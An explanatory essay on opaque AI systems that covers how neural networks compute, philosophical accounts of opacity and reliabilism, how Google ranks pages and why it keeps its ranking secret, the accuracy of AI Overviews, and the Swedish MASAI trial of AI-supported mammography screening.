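# Opaque AI systems: when reliability is enough and when people are owed an explanation

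## What makes a neural network opaque, and two questions to ask of it

A computer system is opaque to a person who does not know how it gets from its input to its output. Many of today's systems are opaque to nearly everyone who deals with them. A search engine ranks web pages by a formula its owner keeps secret. Other software marks suspicious patches on mammograms, scores borrowers and sifts job applications. Some of it runs on neural networks, programs whose workings even their builders cannot fully follow. People still use these systems, mostly because they work. Whether that is reason enough depends on who is asking. A radiologist may be satisfied with knowing the software's error rate, while a rejected job applicant wants to know what happened to their own application.

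### How a neural network computes

A neural network chains together many small calculations, each done by a unit. The unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the total. The result is the unit's activation value. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a unit with the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and a bias of 0.5. The products are 0.10, 0.18 and 0.09, and adding the bias brings the total to 0.87. The unit then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1, and gets an activation value of 0.70.

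A single unit cannot do much. For example, it cannot compute the rule for a staircase light, with one switch at the bottom and one at the top, that is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this rule XOR, and Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that it is beyond a single unit. The unit relies on one weighted sum, in which flipping the top switch up always pushes the total in the same direction, whatever the position of the bottom switch. But flipping the top switch up has to turn the light on when the bottom switch is down and off when the bottom switch is up.

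Arranging units in layers, so that one layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, solves the problem. The network below comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*. Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. The middle layer has two units, h1 and h2, and their fixed function leaves a positive total alone and replaces a negative one with 0:

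h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
output = h1 − 2 × h2

| Switches up | x1, x2 | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 (off) |
| Bottom only | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| Top only | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (on) |
| Both | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 (off) |

This network is small enough for anyone to understand. Its six weights and three biases (two of them zero) specify it completely. The unit h1 counts the switches that are up, h2 is above zero only when both are up, and the output is the count, minus 2 when both are up.

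The weights start as small random numbers. For any serious task, a procedure called training then adjusts them, with nobody choosing the values by hand. *But what is a Neural Network?*, from the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, teaches the method with pictures of handwritten digits, each labelled with the right answer. For every picture, the training program squares the difference between each output and its correct value, then adds up the squares. The average of these sums over all the pictures is called the cost. Calculus gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the cost falls fastest. The program makes a small nudge, measures the cost again, and repeats this a very large number of times, a procedure engineers call gradient descent.

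Training of this kind leaves weights that are hard to interpret even when nobody keeps them secret. The labels specify what the last layer should produce but not what the middle layers should, which is why engineers call those layers hidden. Many different sets of weights can also produce the same outputs. In the staircase network, if both weights going into h1 are multiplied by 3.7 and the weight coming out of it is divided by 3.7, the light behaves exactly as before. But it is harder to see that h1 is a counter when the weights are 3.7 and 0.27 instead of 1 and 1. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that gradient descent would usually not find a solution as clean as the one in the table.

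### From nine numbers to billions

Even for a network as small as the digit network, reading the weights fails to explain how it works. The network has 784 inputs, one for the brightness of each pixel, then two hidden layers of 16 units and ten outputs, one per digit, for a total of 13,002 weights and biases. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly. The hope was that the first hidden layer would respond to little edges and the second to loops and strokes. But 3Blue1Brown's *Analyzing our neural network* plots the weights as pictures, and they look "almost random". When given random noise, the network classified it as a 5 as confidently as it would a real 5.

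All 13,002 numbers are open to inspection. A person with a calculator could do the roughly 13,000 multiplications for one image in about 36 hours, at ten seconds each. She would then know every step that led the network to classify the image as a 5, but if asked why it did so, she could only recite those steps.

Language models, which are neural networks trained on text to predict and produce text, have billions of weights, and some developers publish every one. Reading a billion numbers at one a second takes almost 32 years. The bigger problem is that no weight means anything alone, because its effect depends on the values arriving from all the layers before it. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows a comparison from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer recorded the path of every molecule in a glass of water, the record would be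 complete, but nobody reading it would recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, a whole research field searches language models' activations, the lists of numbers they compute at each layer, for patterns that a person can name.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) holds that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in practice and in principle. The staircase network is a counterexample, though a trivial one. Opacity comes with size and training, and a neural network small enough to check can be followed step by step.

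### Three sources of opacity

In 2016 the researcher Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why a system may be opaque. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) summarises them and adapts them to the governance of AI. A company or a state may keep the system's workings secret, the person concerned may lack the training to read code, or the system may be a product of machine learning on such a scale that even experts with full access cannot understand how it works.

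Burrell separated these sources of opacity because each calls for a different remedy. A lender's scoring formula can be simple enough for a schoolchild to follow and still be opaque to every borrower because the lender will not show it. Publishing the formula, or letting a sworn outsider inspect it, ends that secrecy. Publication does little for people who cannot understand what is published, and who need teaching or an expert on their side. None of these remedies helps when a network's own engineers cannot follow it, which leaves a choice between better research tools and a simpler model. Real systems often combine the sources, and a company that says its system is too complex to explain may also be keeping parts of it secret.

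Opacity in this sense depends on who is trying to understand the system, and when. Much of the later philosophy starts from Humphreys's definition, which says that a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know "all of the epistemically relevant elements" of it, meaning roughly the steps that bear on whether its result deserves belief. A hiring program can thus be opaque to an applicant but not to the programmer who wrote it, and it can stop being opaque to a new employee who learns how it works. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to someone who could never know all those elements, given the kind of being they are. Opacity that comes from secrecy or lack of training is not essential, because it can end. Humphreys thought that computer simulations, his own subject, were essentially opaque to all of us because they run through too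 many steps too fast.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition unclear about what the "elements" are. If they are large stages of a computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the process is not opaque. If they are single additions, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it hard to know and understand why its outcomes arise.

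The example of the person with the calculator supports Beisbart's view. Humphreys wrote in 2004 that a computation would become transparent if it were slowed down until a human could examine each step. The person with the calculator has examined each step, but she still doesn't understand the computation. Humphreys could answer that the relevant elements include more than the multiplications, but then someone has to say what else they include. Treating opacity as a matter of degree also suits practical decisions better, because a hospital or a bank usually has to choose between a system that is hard to understand and one that is less hard.

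### Transparency, interpretability, explanation

People who object to opaque systems ask for several different things, often under one name. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, uses "transparency" to mean revealing or explaining the functions and values that produce an output. It is more useful to divide this into separate requests, for example when a bank turns down a loan.

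Transparency, in the narrower sense, is disclosure of facts about the system, such as whether the bank uses software at all, what data go in, which criteria count, what the code is, and how the system performed in tests. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how the model computes its outputs, and also the name of the research that tries to increase it. An explanation tells a particular person, here the applicant, why the system produced one particular output. A bank could be transparent about its model's 13,002 weights by publishing them, without making the model interpretable. It could also explain the refusal by telling the applicant that two missed payments decided the matter, without publishing anything.

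Some models are inherently interpretable, meaning that their formula is simple enough to serve as the explanation. Suppose a lender gives 30 points for five years in the same job, 20 for a clean payment record and more for savings, and approves anyone who reaches 60. An applicant with 50 points can see where the other ten might come from. An opaque model needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the output. One such method covers up parts of a picture and tests which omissions change the answer. Durán retells the well-known case of a classifier that was meant to tell wolves from huskies but relied on the snow in the background.

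That discovery was useful, but a post-hoc explanation is itself a claim about the model, produced by a separate method, and it can be wrong without the recipient being able to tell. A points table avoids this problem because it is its own explanation, but it needs inputs that already mean something, such as years in a job. The digit network's inputs are brightness values, and it is hard to say how many points pixel 311 should earn. For decades engineers dealt with this by designing meaningful inputs by hand for each task. Deep learning, which uses networks with many layers, leaves that work to training, so the features it learns don't come with meanings supplied by engineers.

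### Reliability as a reason to believe

A system's reliability is how often its outputs are right over a stated range of cases. It can be measured even when nobody can interpret the system, if there is some ground truth, a later or independent fact to check the output against, such as a biopsy result for a mammogram. The resulting figure applies only to the stated range. The digit network's 96%, for example, holds for neat, centred digits of one size, but not for a small digit drawn in a corner.

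On one philosophical theory, a record of this sort is enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) credits the theory's classic statement to Alvin Goldman, who argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Eyesight and memory count as reliable, but wishful thinking does not. Goldman left the required share of true beliefs vague, somewhere well above half but short of all. The believer doesn't need to know how the process works, just as people relied on their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. This makes the theory attractive to anyone defending opaque machines.

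The standard objections to the theory apply to software with little change. Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, who is perfectly reliable as a clairvoyant but has no evidence that he is clairvoyant. One day he finds himself believing that the President is in New York. Most readers feel that Norman isn't justified in believing this. A clinic is in the same position if it installs an untested program that happens to be accurate. Jonathan Vogel's example is Roxanne, who trusts her fuel gauge but has never looked in the tank. Each time the gauge reads "full", she infers that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. She concludes from this run of successes that the gauge is accurate. Any vendor who grades a system against the system's own outputs is reasoning the same way.

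The generality problem also concerns the range of cases. When Smith sees a maple through the window on a sunny afternoon, the process that needs to be reliable could be eyesight in general or the recognition of trees in good light. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several replies and no agreed solution. For software, the choice of range is partly practical, and it can decide whether a program counts as reliable. A program may do well on patients overall but badly on patients under forty, and a woman of thirty-five has reason to care about how it does on her age group.

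### The user's question and the scored person's question

Someone who must act on an output asks, *may I rely on this output?* Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, give the example of a police officer who steers a robot through a suspected bomb laboratory. The screen shows "door, 100%". A novice may take that as certainty, while someone who knows the software's limits will be more careful, so the same output can lead one user to a reliable judgement and another to an unreliable one. They also argue that the required rate of success should depend on how serious the consequences of an error would be. Both points still concern reliability, but they make the user's question harder to answer with one number. Computational reliabilism, the approach they are refining, adds to Goldman's theory the requirement that users have reasons for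 thinking the system reliable, which deals with the case of Norman.

Humphreys came to doubt that a success rate could settle even the user's question. Durán illustrates this doubt with a face-recognition program that has an excellent record of identifying suspects and then picks out an innocent person. One error barely changes the success rate, but Humphreys held that an error this serious can be grounds for no longer trusting the program at all. Durán replies that such errors arise where some indicator of reliability was missing, inadequate or incorrect, and that the remedy is to set better conditions for trust in the first place.

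Both philosophers are discussing what the forensic expert should believe. The person the program picked out already knows that the output is false, so a better estimate of the error rate would not help them. They want to know why they got this result and how they can correct it. So does a borrower, a job applicant or a teacher with a bad score. An average over thousands of other people does not answer those questions. A system that does answer them can still be inaccurate. For example, a points table can show a borrower exactly which ten points were missing but predict repayment poorly.

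The second half of the scored person's question concerns contestability, the practical ability to find an error in a decision and have it corrected. Besides an explanation, the person needs to know that a system played a part and needs a hearing from somebody with the authority to change the result. How much of the system the person needs to see depends on where the error is. If the bank's file lists two missed payments and the applicant missed none, the applicant can find the error by looking at the file, without understanding the model. If the file is correct but the model weighs it wrongly, the applicant cannot find the error without some account of the weighing, and the bank may be unable to give one for a large neural network.

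## Web search engines: a secret ranking judged by its results

Billions of people rely on web rankings whose formula they have never seen, and few of them complain. Someone who searches for a train timetable opens the first link and knows within seconds whether it is the right page. Because they can check the result so quickly, they have much less need for an explanation of the ranking. This check is less useful to someone researching a disputed question, and it doesn't help a shop whose site appears on the fourth page of results.

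### How Google ranks pages

In the US government's antitrust case against Google, the US District Court for the District of Columbia gave an unusually detailed public account of how a search engine works (*United States of America et al. v. Google LLC*, 2024). A program called a crawler starts from a list of websites, copies their pages and follows the links on them to further pages. Google keeps hundreds of billions of pages, out of trillions, in an index, the database from which all results come. For each query, the engine retrieves tens of thousands of pages, scores several hundred of them closely and shows the top ten or so.

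The scoring began with links. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google in 1998, treated a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and they gave more weight to votes from pages that had themselves collected many votes. Their formula is called PageRank:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × (the sum of PR(q)/L(q) over all pages q that link to p)

Here N is the number of pages, L(q) is the number of links on page q, and d is a "damping factor", usually 0.85. The formula describes a reader who, with probability d, follows a random link on the current page and otherwise jumps to a random page on the web. A page's PageRank is the share of time this reader spends there in the long run.

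Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. The random jumps give each page 0.15/3 = 0.05, and the links supply the rest:

PR(A) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(C)
PR(B) = 0.05 + 0.85 × PR(A)/2
PR(C) = 0.05 + 0.85 × (PR(A)/2 + PR(B))

Each score depends on the others, so a program starts by giving every page a score of one third. It then calculates the right-hand sides of the equations and feeds the results back in until they stop changing.

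| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.192 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.454 | 0.192 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.406 |
| Final | 0.388 | 0.215 | 0.397 |

C ranks first because two pages link to it. Only C links to A, but C links to no other page, so A gets C's whole vote and ranks just below it. B gets only half of A's vote.

PageRank doesn't depend on what the user typed, so Google combines it with many other measures, which its engineers call signals. PageRank was still an input to Google's score for page quality in 2025, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's later ruling on remedies, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025). Google has over 100 raw signals, according to the US Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), notes that became a court exhibit. Three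 basic signals measure how well a page fits a query: the links pointing to the page, the words on it, and how long earlier users stayed there before going back to the results. Another signal, Navboost, uses 13 months of records of the pages people clicked after each query.

Google began adding neural networks to its search engine in about 2015. One of them, RankEmbed, turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then multiplies the query's list by the page's list position by position and adds up the products. A high total means a good match. RankEmbed can therefore find a page about cars for someone who typed "automobile".

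Even so, Google can see how most of the ranking works. Its engineers make almost every signal by hand, apart from the neural systems RankBrain and DeepRank, according to the US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025). They look at the data, choose a curve such as the sigmoid, and set its thresholds. Kim said they do this by hand so that Google knows what to fix when something breaks. Nayak testified at the trial that deep learning systems "are much harder to understand" and that Google had not turned its ranking over to them. He also demonstrated an internal screen that compares any two results signal by signal. An engineer could use it to show a shop owner much of why a competitor's page ranks higher.

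In Burrell's terms, then, Google's ranking is opaque mainly because Google keeps it secret, which it could stop doing. Secrecy may not remain the main source of opacity, since Nayak said in the January 2025 call that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with a larger role for language models.

### Why publication could make the results worse

Lucas Introna and Helen Nissenbaum are the best-known advocates of publishing search engines' algorithms in detail. They argue, according to Elgesem's *Search engines and the problem of transparency*, that everyone uses and trusts search engines but nobody outside the companies can tell whether the engines are biased.

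Elgesem (2008), in *Search engines and the public use of reason*, replies that publication would itself bias the results, because website owners would use the details to push their own pages up. In the three-page web, suppose the owner of B sets up ten new pages, each linking only to B. B's score rises from 55% of A's score to 79%, although nothing on B has improved. Something similar happened on the real web, where, according to Nayak, advertisers built huge sites of useless articles, known as content farms, to catch searchers and show them ads. Kim said that some of these farms paid students 50 cents an article. Google had to develop new quality signals in response.

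So search engines keep their ranking methods secret partly to keep the results reliable, because website owners change their pages when they learn what a search engine rewards. This reason for secrecy is unusual. It doesn't apply to mammogram software, for example, because publishing the code doesn't change the shape of a tumour.

Elgesem concludes that a search company must publish its policies and keep to them, but has no duty to publish the details of its algorithms. GoTo, a search engine of the late 1990s, sold its top positions to the highest bidder, and Elgesem sees nothing wrong with that, provided its users knew. Google tells its users that nobody can buy a place among the ordinary results, so it would be deceiving them if it sold one. Users can't check, however, whether a company follows its published policy. Elgesem trusts Google to do so because cheating would hurt its business.

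The amount of secrecy needed to fight spam is still in dispute. In 2025 the US District Court ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of its data, including the spam score of each page in the index, but not its quality and popularity signals. In an affidavit quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026), Google's head of search, Elizabeth Reid, objected that "fighting spam depends on obscurity". Spammers with leaked scores could, for example, buy or hack the sites that Google considers safe. In May 2026 the judge refused to suspend the order for the time being, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). He wrote that data-sharing was still months away and that neither side had any "concrete point of reference" for the harm it might do.

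Most of the evidence for secrecy comes from Google, which would want to hide its methods from competitors even if spam did not exist. Kim also suggested that partial disclosure is safe. Leaked internal documents had already revealed the names of some ranking components, but he thought nobody could reconstruct the system from them alone, because they lacked the curves and thresholds. If so, Google could publish what its signals measure and keep the settings secret. The Noisy Channel's *Google and Transparency* (2010) accepts that full publication would do harm at present, but expresses hope for something nobody has built so far, a ranking method that spammers could not exploit even if they knew how it worked.

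Competition might make disclosure less necessary. Granka (2010) observes that search engines developed under market pressure, without the transparency and public oversight that Introna and Nissenbaum wanted. But Google has faced limited pressure from users leaving. The US District Court found that nearly 90% of US queries went through Google in 2020, and that in 2021 the company paid over $26 billion for preset placement on phones and browsers and for related deals.

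### Judging a ranking by its results

Outsiders can't inspect the formula, so they have to judge the ranking by its results. Google does much the same internally, employing people to rate search results and using their scores to measure quality and train RankEmbed. Clicks would be cheaper, but Nayak called them easy to manipulate and a poor guide to what helps users. People also click on the first link partly because it is first, so an engine trained only on clicks would keep reinforcing its existing order. Google treats the raters' opinions as the ground truth, though an opinion about relevance is less objective evidence than a biopsy.

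Precision and recall are two standard measures of search results from information science. De Villiers-Botha's *Re-assessing Google as Epistemic Tool in the Age of Personalisation* traces their use in the philosophy of search to Alvin Goldman. Precision is the share of the returned pages that are relevant, and recall is the share of all the relevant pages on the web that the engine returned. Suppose a search for a drug's side effects returns ten pages, eight of them relevant, while the web holds forty relevant pages. Precision is 8/10, or 80%, and recall is 8/40, or 20%. The user can work out the precision by opening the ten links, but to work out the recall they would need to know about the 32 relevant pages the engine didn't return.

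How well users can check a result depends on the query. Nearly 12% of Google queries come from people who want to reach a particular website, and they know at once whether they have arrived. Answers to a question about a vaccine are harder to check, because a page can be relevant and well written but still wrong. Many users also check very little. Narayanan and De Cremer (2022), in *"Google Told Me So!" On the Bent Testimony of Search Engine Algorithms*, cite an experiment in which people looked longest at the first link and clicked it most, with a sharp drop from the second link on. In another, people preferred the higher links even when they were obviously less relevant.

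### What a searcher may believe

The philosopher Thomas Simpson argued in 2012 that search engines act as "surrogate experts", because people now use them, as they would an expert, to find out which sources to read on a subject they know little about. Precision and recall are therefore not enough to judge a search engine by. Simpson added that good links should come early, that reliable sources should come before merely relevant ones, and that the order should be objective, meaning it should not favour some sources over equally good ones.

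Simpson's example is a search for important philosophers. All the results are accurate, but pages on German philosophers fill the first third of the list and pages on French philosophers the last third. A reader who stops early comes away thinking that France has produced no important philosophers, despite having read nothing false. Simpson worried that personalisation, which adjusts results to a user's past behaviour, would have this effect on a large scale. He advised people to switch it off and saw a case for regulation.

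*Evaluating Google as an Epistemic Tool*, an Institute of Network Cultures blog post that takes its title from Simpson's article, argues that the example is unrealistic because a ranking based on links would mix the nationalities. It also defends some personalisation, as long as search engines make their assumptions visible. Any sensible informant, for example, would assume that a person who asks for a restaurant means one nearby. De Villiers-Botha, by contrast, thinks Simpson was too generous in assuming that personalisation changes the order of reliable sources. A company that depends on advertising has a reason to show people what they like, which may not be reliable. This argument from incentives identifies a risk but does not measure how often unreliable pages move up the ranking.

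Miller and Record (2013), in *Justified Belief in a Digital Age*, ask how secret filtering affects the beliefs people form. They cite the writer Eli Pariser's story of two friends of his, similar in background and politics, who searched Google for "BP" during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. One saw links about the spill on her first page of results, while the other saw nothing about it except an advertisement by BP.

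Reliabilism has trouble with this case. If only the process in the searcher's head has to be reliable, both women used the same process, and reliabilism can't explain the difference between them. If the process includes Google, reliabilists have to treat a woman and a company's computers as one believer, which raises other problems. The rival view that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence also has trouble, since a person's beliefs can fit one-sided evidence perfectly. Miller and Record propose that a belief is justified if it is formed responsibly, which includes finding out, as far as one can, whether one's information is biased or incomplete. On their view, a belief that rests on secretly filtered results is less justified than it would be if the believer knew how the filter worked or consulted other sources.

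The second option matters in practice because it lets a searcher repair the belief without seeing the algorithm. A reliabilist can also answer the objection more directly than Miller and Record allow. Researchers don't need to decide where the mind ends to test how often people who use a certain search engine get the right answer. Such a test would run into the generality problem, though, because the same engine could do very well on BP's share price and badly on what BP has done wrong. Two searches by two friends are weak evidence of how much filtering there is, and Miller and Record themselves call the effect on people's beliefs partly an empirical question.

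Narayanan and De Cremer treat search as a form of testimony, the philosophers' term for learning from what others say. Gunn and Lynch had earlier compared consulting Google to asking someone whom to ask. Narayanan and De Cremer object that this comparison could leave out the ranking. They imagine a site called Xoogle that sends each visitor to a random page. Its visitors depend on other people's writing just as much as Google's do, but nobody would trust it as they trust Google. Users, they argue, treat the top results as if the search engine had asserted them, which is why people say "Google told me". They call this "bent testimony", a phrase they take from Regina Rini, because it is unclear whether anyone has asserted anything. Users move from thinking that a page is worth reading to thinking that it is true.

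Elgesem and the Institute of Network Cultures take the more modest view that a ranking is testimony only about which pages are relevant or which sources are worth consulting. On that view, if the top page is false, its author is at fault. Google has not always thought this defence sufficient. Nayak recalled reports that the top result for "did the Holocaust occur" was a page by a Holocaust denier. Such a page is relevant in the sense that it is about the query, but Google changed the ranking so that reliable pages came first, and in doing so took some responsibility for what users would believe.

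### Missing pages

The weakest point in the case for judging search engines by their results is that users can notice a bad result but not a missing one. Trying another search engine helps less than it seems to, because different engines can share an index. The US District Court found in 2024 that only Google and Bing maintained full indexes of the web that produced results for the public. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo took their results from Bing, so a user who compared all four engines was seeing results from only two indexes.

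Comparing results is also least useful for queries that depend on obscure sources, which is where people need it most. Witnesses told the court that a new company can fairly soon build an index that answers 80% of queries, but that the remaining 20% depend on rare and obscure sources. An OpenAI executive, Nick Turley, said of such sources that "we may not know that they even exist". Like its users, a search company can't count the relevant pages that its crawler has never found.

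A specific suspicion is easier to test than a general one. Simpson's reader could search for "French philosophers" and find the gap in a second. But the reader has to think of that search first, and someone who has never heard of a side effect will not search for it by name.

### Answers written by AI

Google now places an AI Overview above many of its search results. A language model writes this text, which answers the user's question and cites some pages. By July 2025, more than two billion people a month were seeing these overviews, according to The Deep View's *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (2026). The overviews change what users have to check, because they seem to make opening a link unnecessary.

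The startup Oumi tested the overviews for the *New York Times*, using SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with known answers. Between October 2025 and February 2026, when Google moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3, the share of correct answers rose from 85% to 91%, as reported in The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. Oumi also checked every claim in an overview against the passages it cited. Of 1,609 overviews by Gemini 3, only 39% were both correct and fully supported by their sources, according to Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. On the 158 questions for which Oumi had usable overviews from both models, the answers got better and the support got worse:

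| Overviews on the same 158 questions | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Right answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Right answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

These figures need caution. An unsupported claim may still be true. Oumi could not see everything Google had fed into the model, so some claims may have had support elsewhere on the cited pages. Oumi used an OpenAI language model to judge correctness and one of its own to judge support, and its staff checked small samples of the verdicts by hand. Oumi also sells tools for building such models. Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't resemble what people search for. Gemini 3 is also no longer Google's best model. Still, the direction of the comparison matters to anyone who relies on the sources as a check, because overviews can become more accurate and harder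 to verify at the same time.

Most users don't try to verify them anyway. The Pew Research Center followed the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a source cited in the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. Part of that gap may come from the kind of question that triggers a summary, since a simple factual question needs fewer clicks. But so few people open the cited sources that these can hardly protect most readers from errors. Those readers' trust in an overview rests on the system's average accuracy, which they can't easily find out for their kind of question.

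### The people and businesses that are ranked

A shop owner has a different problem from a searcher. The owner can see that the shop has dropped from the first page of results to the fourth and that sales have fallen, but not why. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for giving its own price-comparison service a prominent place while demoting competitors, the highest-placed of which appeared on average only on the fourth page. The competitors could see their traffic falling, but the Commission took about seven years to establish the cause. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in 2024.

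EU law has since given businesses some right to know how search engines rank them. The Platform-to-Business Regulation, which took effect in July 2020, required search engines to publish in plain language the main parameters of their ranking and the relative importance of each. They also had to say whether payment could influence it. But they did not have to disclose their algorithms, or any detail that would with reasonable certainty let others harm consumers by manipulating the results. This is close to Elgesem's compromise and has the same limitation. A shop owner learns that links and page quality matter, but not why a particular shop ranks low. In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the regulation, saying that newer laws largely cover the same matters.

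Under one of those laws, the Digital Services Act, the Commission can require the largest search engines to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms to its officials. This avoids the spam problem because the explanation isn't made public. The officials can also check whether a company keeps to its published policy, which no one could do under Elgesem's compromise.

The Digital Markets Act goes further and regulates the ranking itself. It forbids Google to favour its own services and requires it to rank on transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions. In March 2025 the Commission told Google its preliminary view that the company was still favouring its own services. In November 2025 it opened another investigation, into whether Google unfairly demotes news sites that carry material from commercial partners. Google says this policy fights spam, which is also its reason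 for keeping the ranking secret, and the Commission has to decide whether that reason justifies demoting the publishers. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must share search data with competitors, including which AI chatbot providers qualify to receive it.

None of this does much to help a private person whose name brings up something damaging. In Spain, Mario Costeja González found that a search for his name led to newspaper notices from 1998 about the forced sale of his property to pay social security debts. The notices were accurate, and the search engine had worked as intended. In 2014 the EU's highest court ruled that people can ask a search engine to remove such links from the results for their name when the information is inadequate, irrelevant or out of date. If the search engine refuses, they can go to a data protection authority or a court. Costeja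 González did not need to know how Google had ranked the notices, because he could see the result he objected to and say what was wrong with it.

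## AI that reads mammograms: trust based on trials

A woman whose mammogram comes back clear cannot check the result herself, and if the reading was wrong she may not find out for a year or more. Screening programmes record what happens to tens of thousands of women, so they can measure how often a method of reading mammograms finds cancer, even if part of the method is a neural network that nobody can follow.

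A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each one, because the second finds some cancers that the first misses. Radiologists in Germany's screening programme interpret hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Many countries are short of radiologists, so they have a strong practical reason to let software do some of the reading.

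### How the MASAI trial worked

The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe its design in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. Women aged 40 to 80 who came for routine screening at four sites in southwest Sweden took part unless they opted out. After the radiographer had taken the images, a computer randomly assigned each examination to one of two reading methods. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the other group, a neural network called Transpara scored each examination first.

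ScreenPoint Medical, a Dutch company, developed Transpara with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. Biopsy results supplied the labels for more than 10,000 cancers. Some of the labelled images were earlier mammograms showing cancers that radiologists had missed. Transpara gives each new examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, Transpara also marked suspicious spots, and the radiologists turned on these marks after first looking at the images without them. The radiologists alone decided whether to recall a woman for further tests.

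These are the results by score for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| Risk score | Readers | Women | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | One | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | One | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 208 | 72.3 |

The table may make the software look slightly better than it is, because radiologists who knew that an examination had scored 10 probably looked at it more closely. The comparison between the two groups of women doesn't have this problem.

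### What the researchers found

The researchers first checked safety after 80,000 women had enrolled. They could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women, but it was 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group. By December 2022 they had enrolled 105,934 women, whom they then followed for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates and workload below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026).

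| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Screen readings | 44% fewer | – |

Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. They tend to be more dangerous than cancers found at screening, and the researchers chose them as the trial's main measure. The aim was to show that reading with AI led to at most 20% more of them. The observed ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole confidence interval is below 1.20, so the AI method met this target. But the confidence interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's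 *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Sensitivity is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or in the interval after it. For the AI group this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or about 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists do not flag. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

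The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit to patients. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 were found between screenings. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some may never have caused any trouble, which doctors call overdiagnosis. At the safety check, radiologists had found 60 in situ cancers with AI and 38 without. These are abnormal cells that have not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some never will. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but it can't show that finding it helped the patient. As Sánchez points out, none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

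None of these results depends on knowing how Transpara works. A computer randomly assigned each woman to a reading method, so the two groups were otherwise alike, and a large difference between them most likely comes from the method. Nobody can say why the network gives one examination a 10 and another a 7. The marks show a radiologist where to look, but not what the network responded to.

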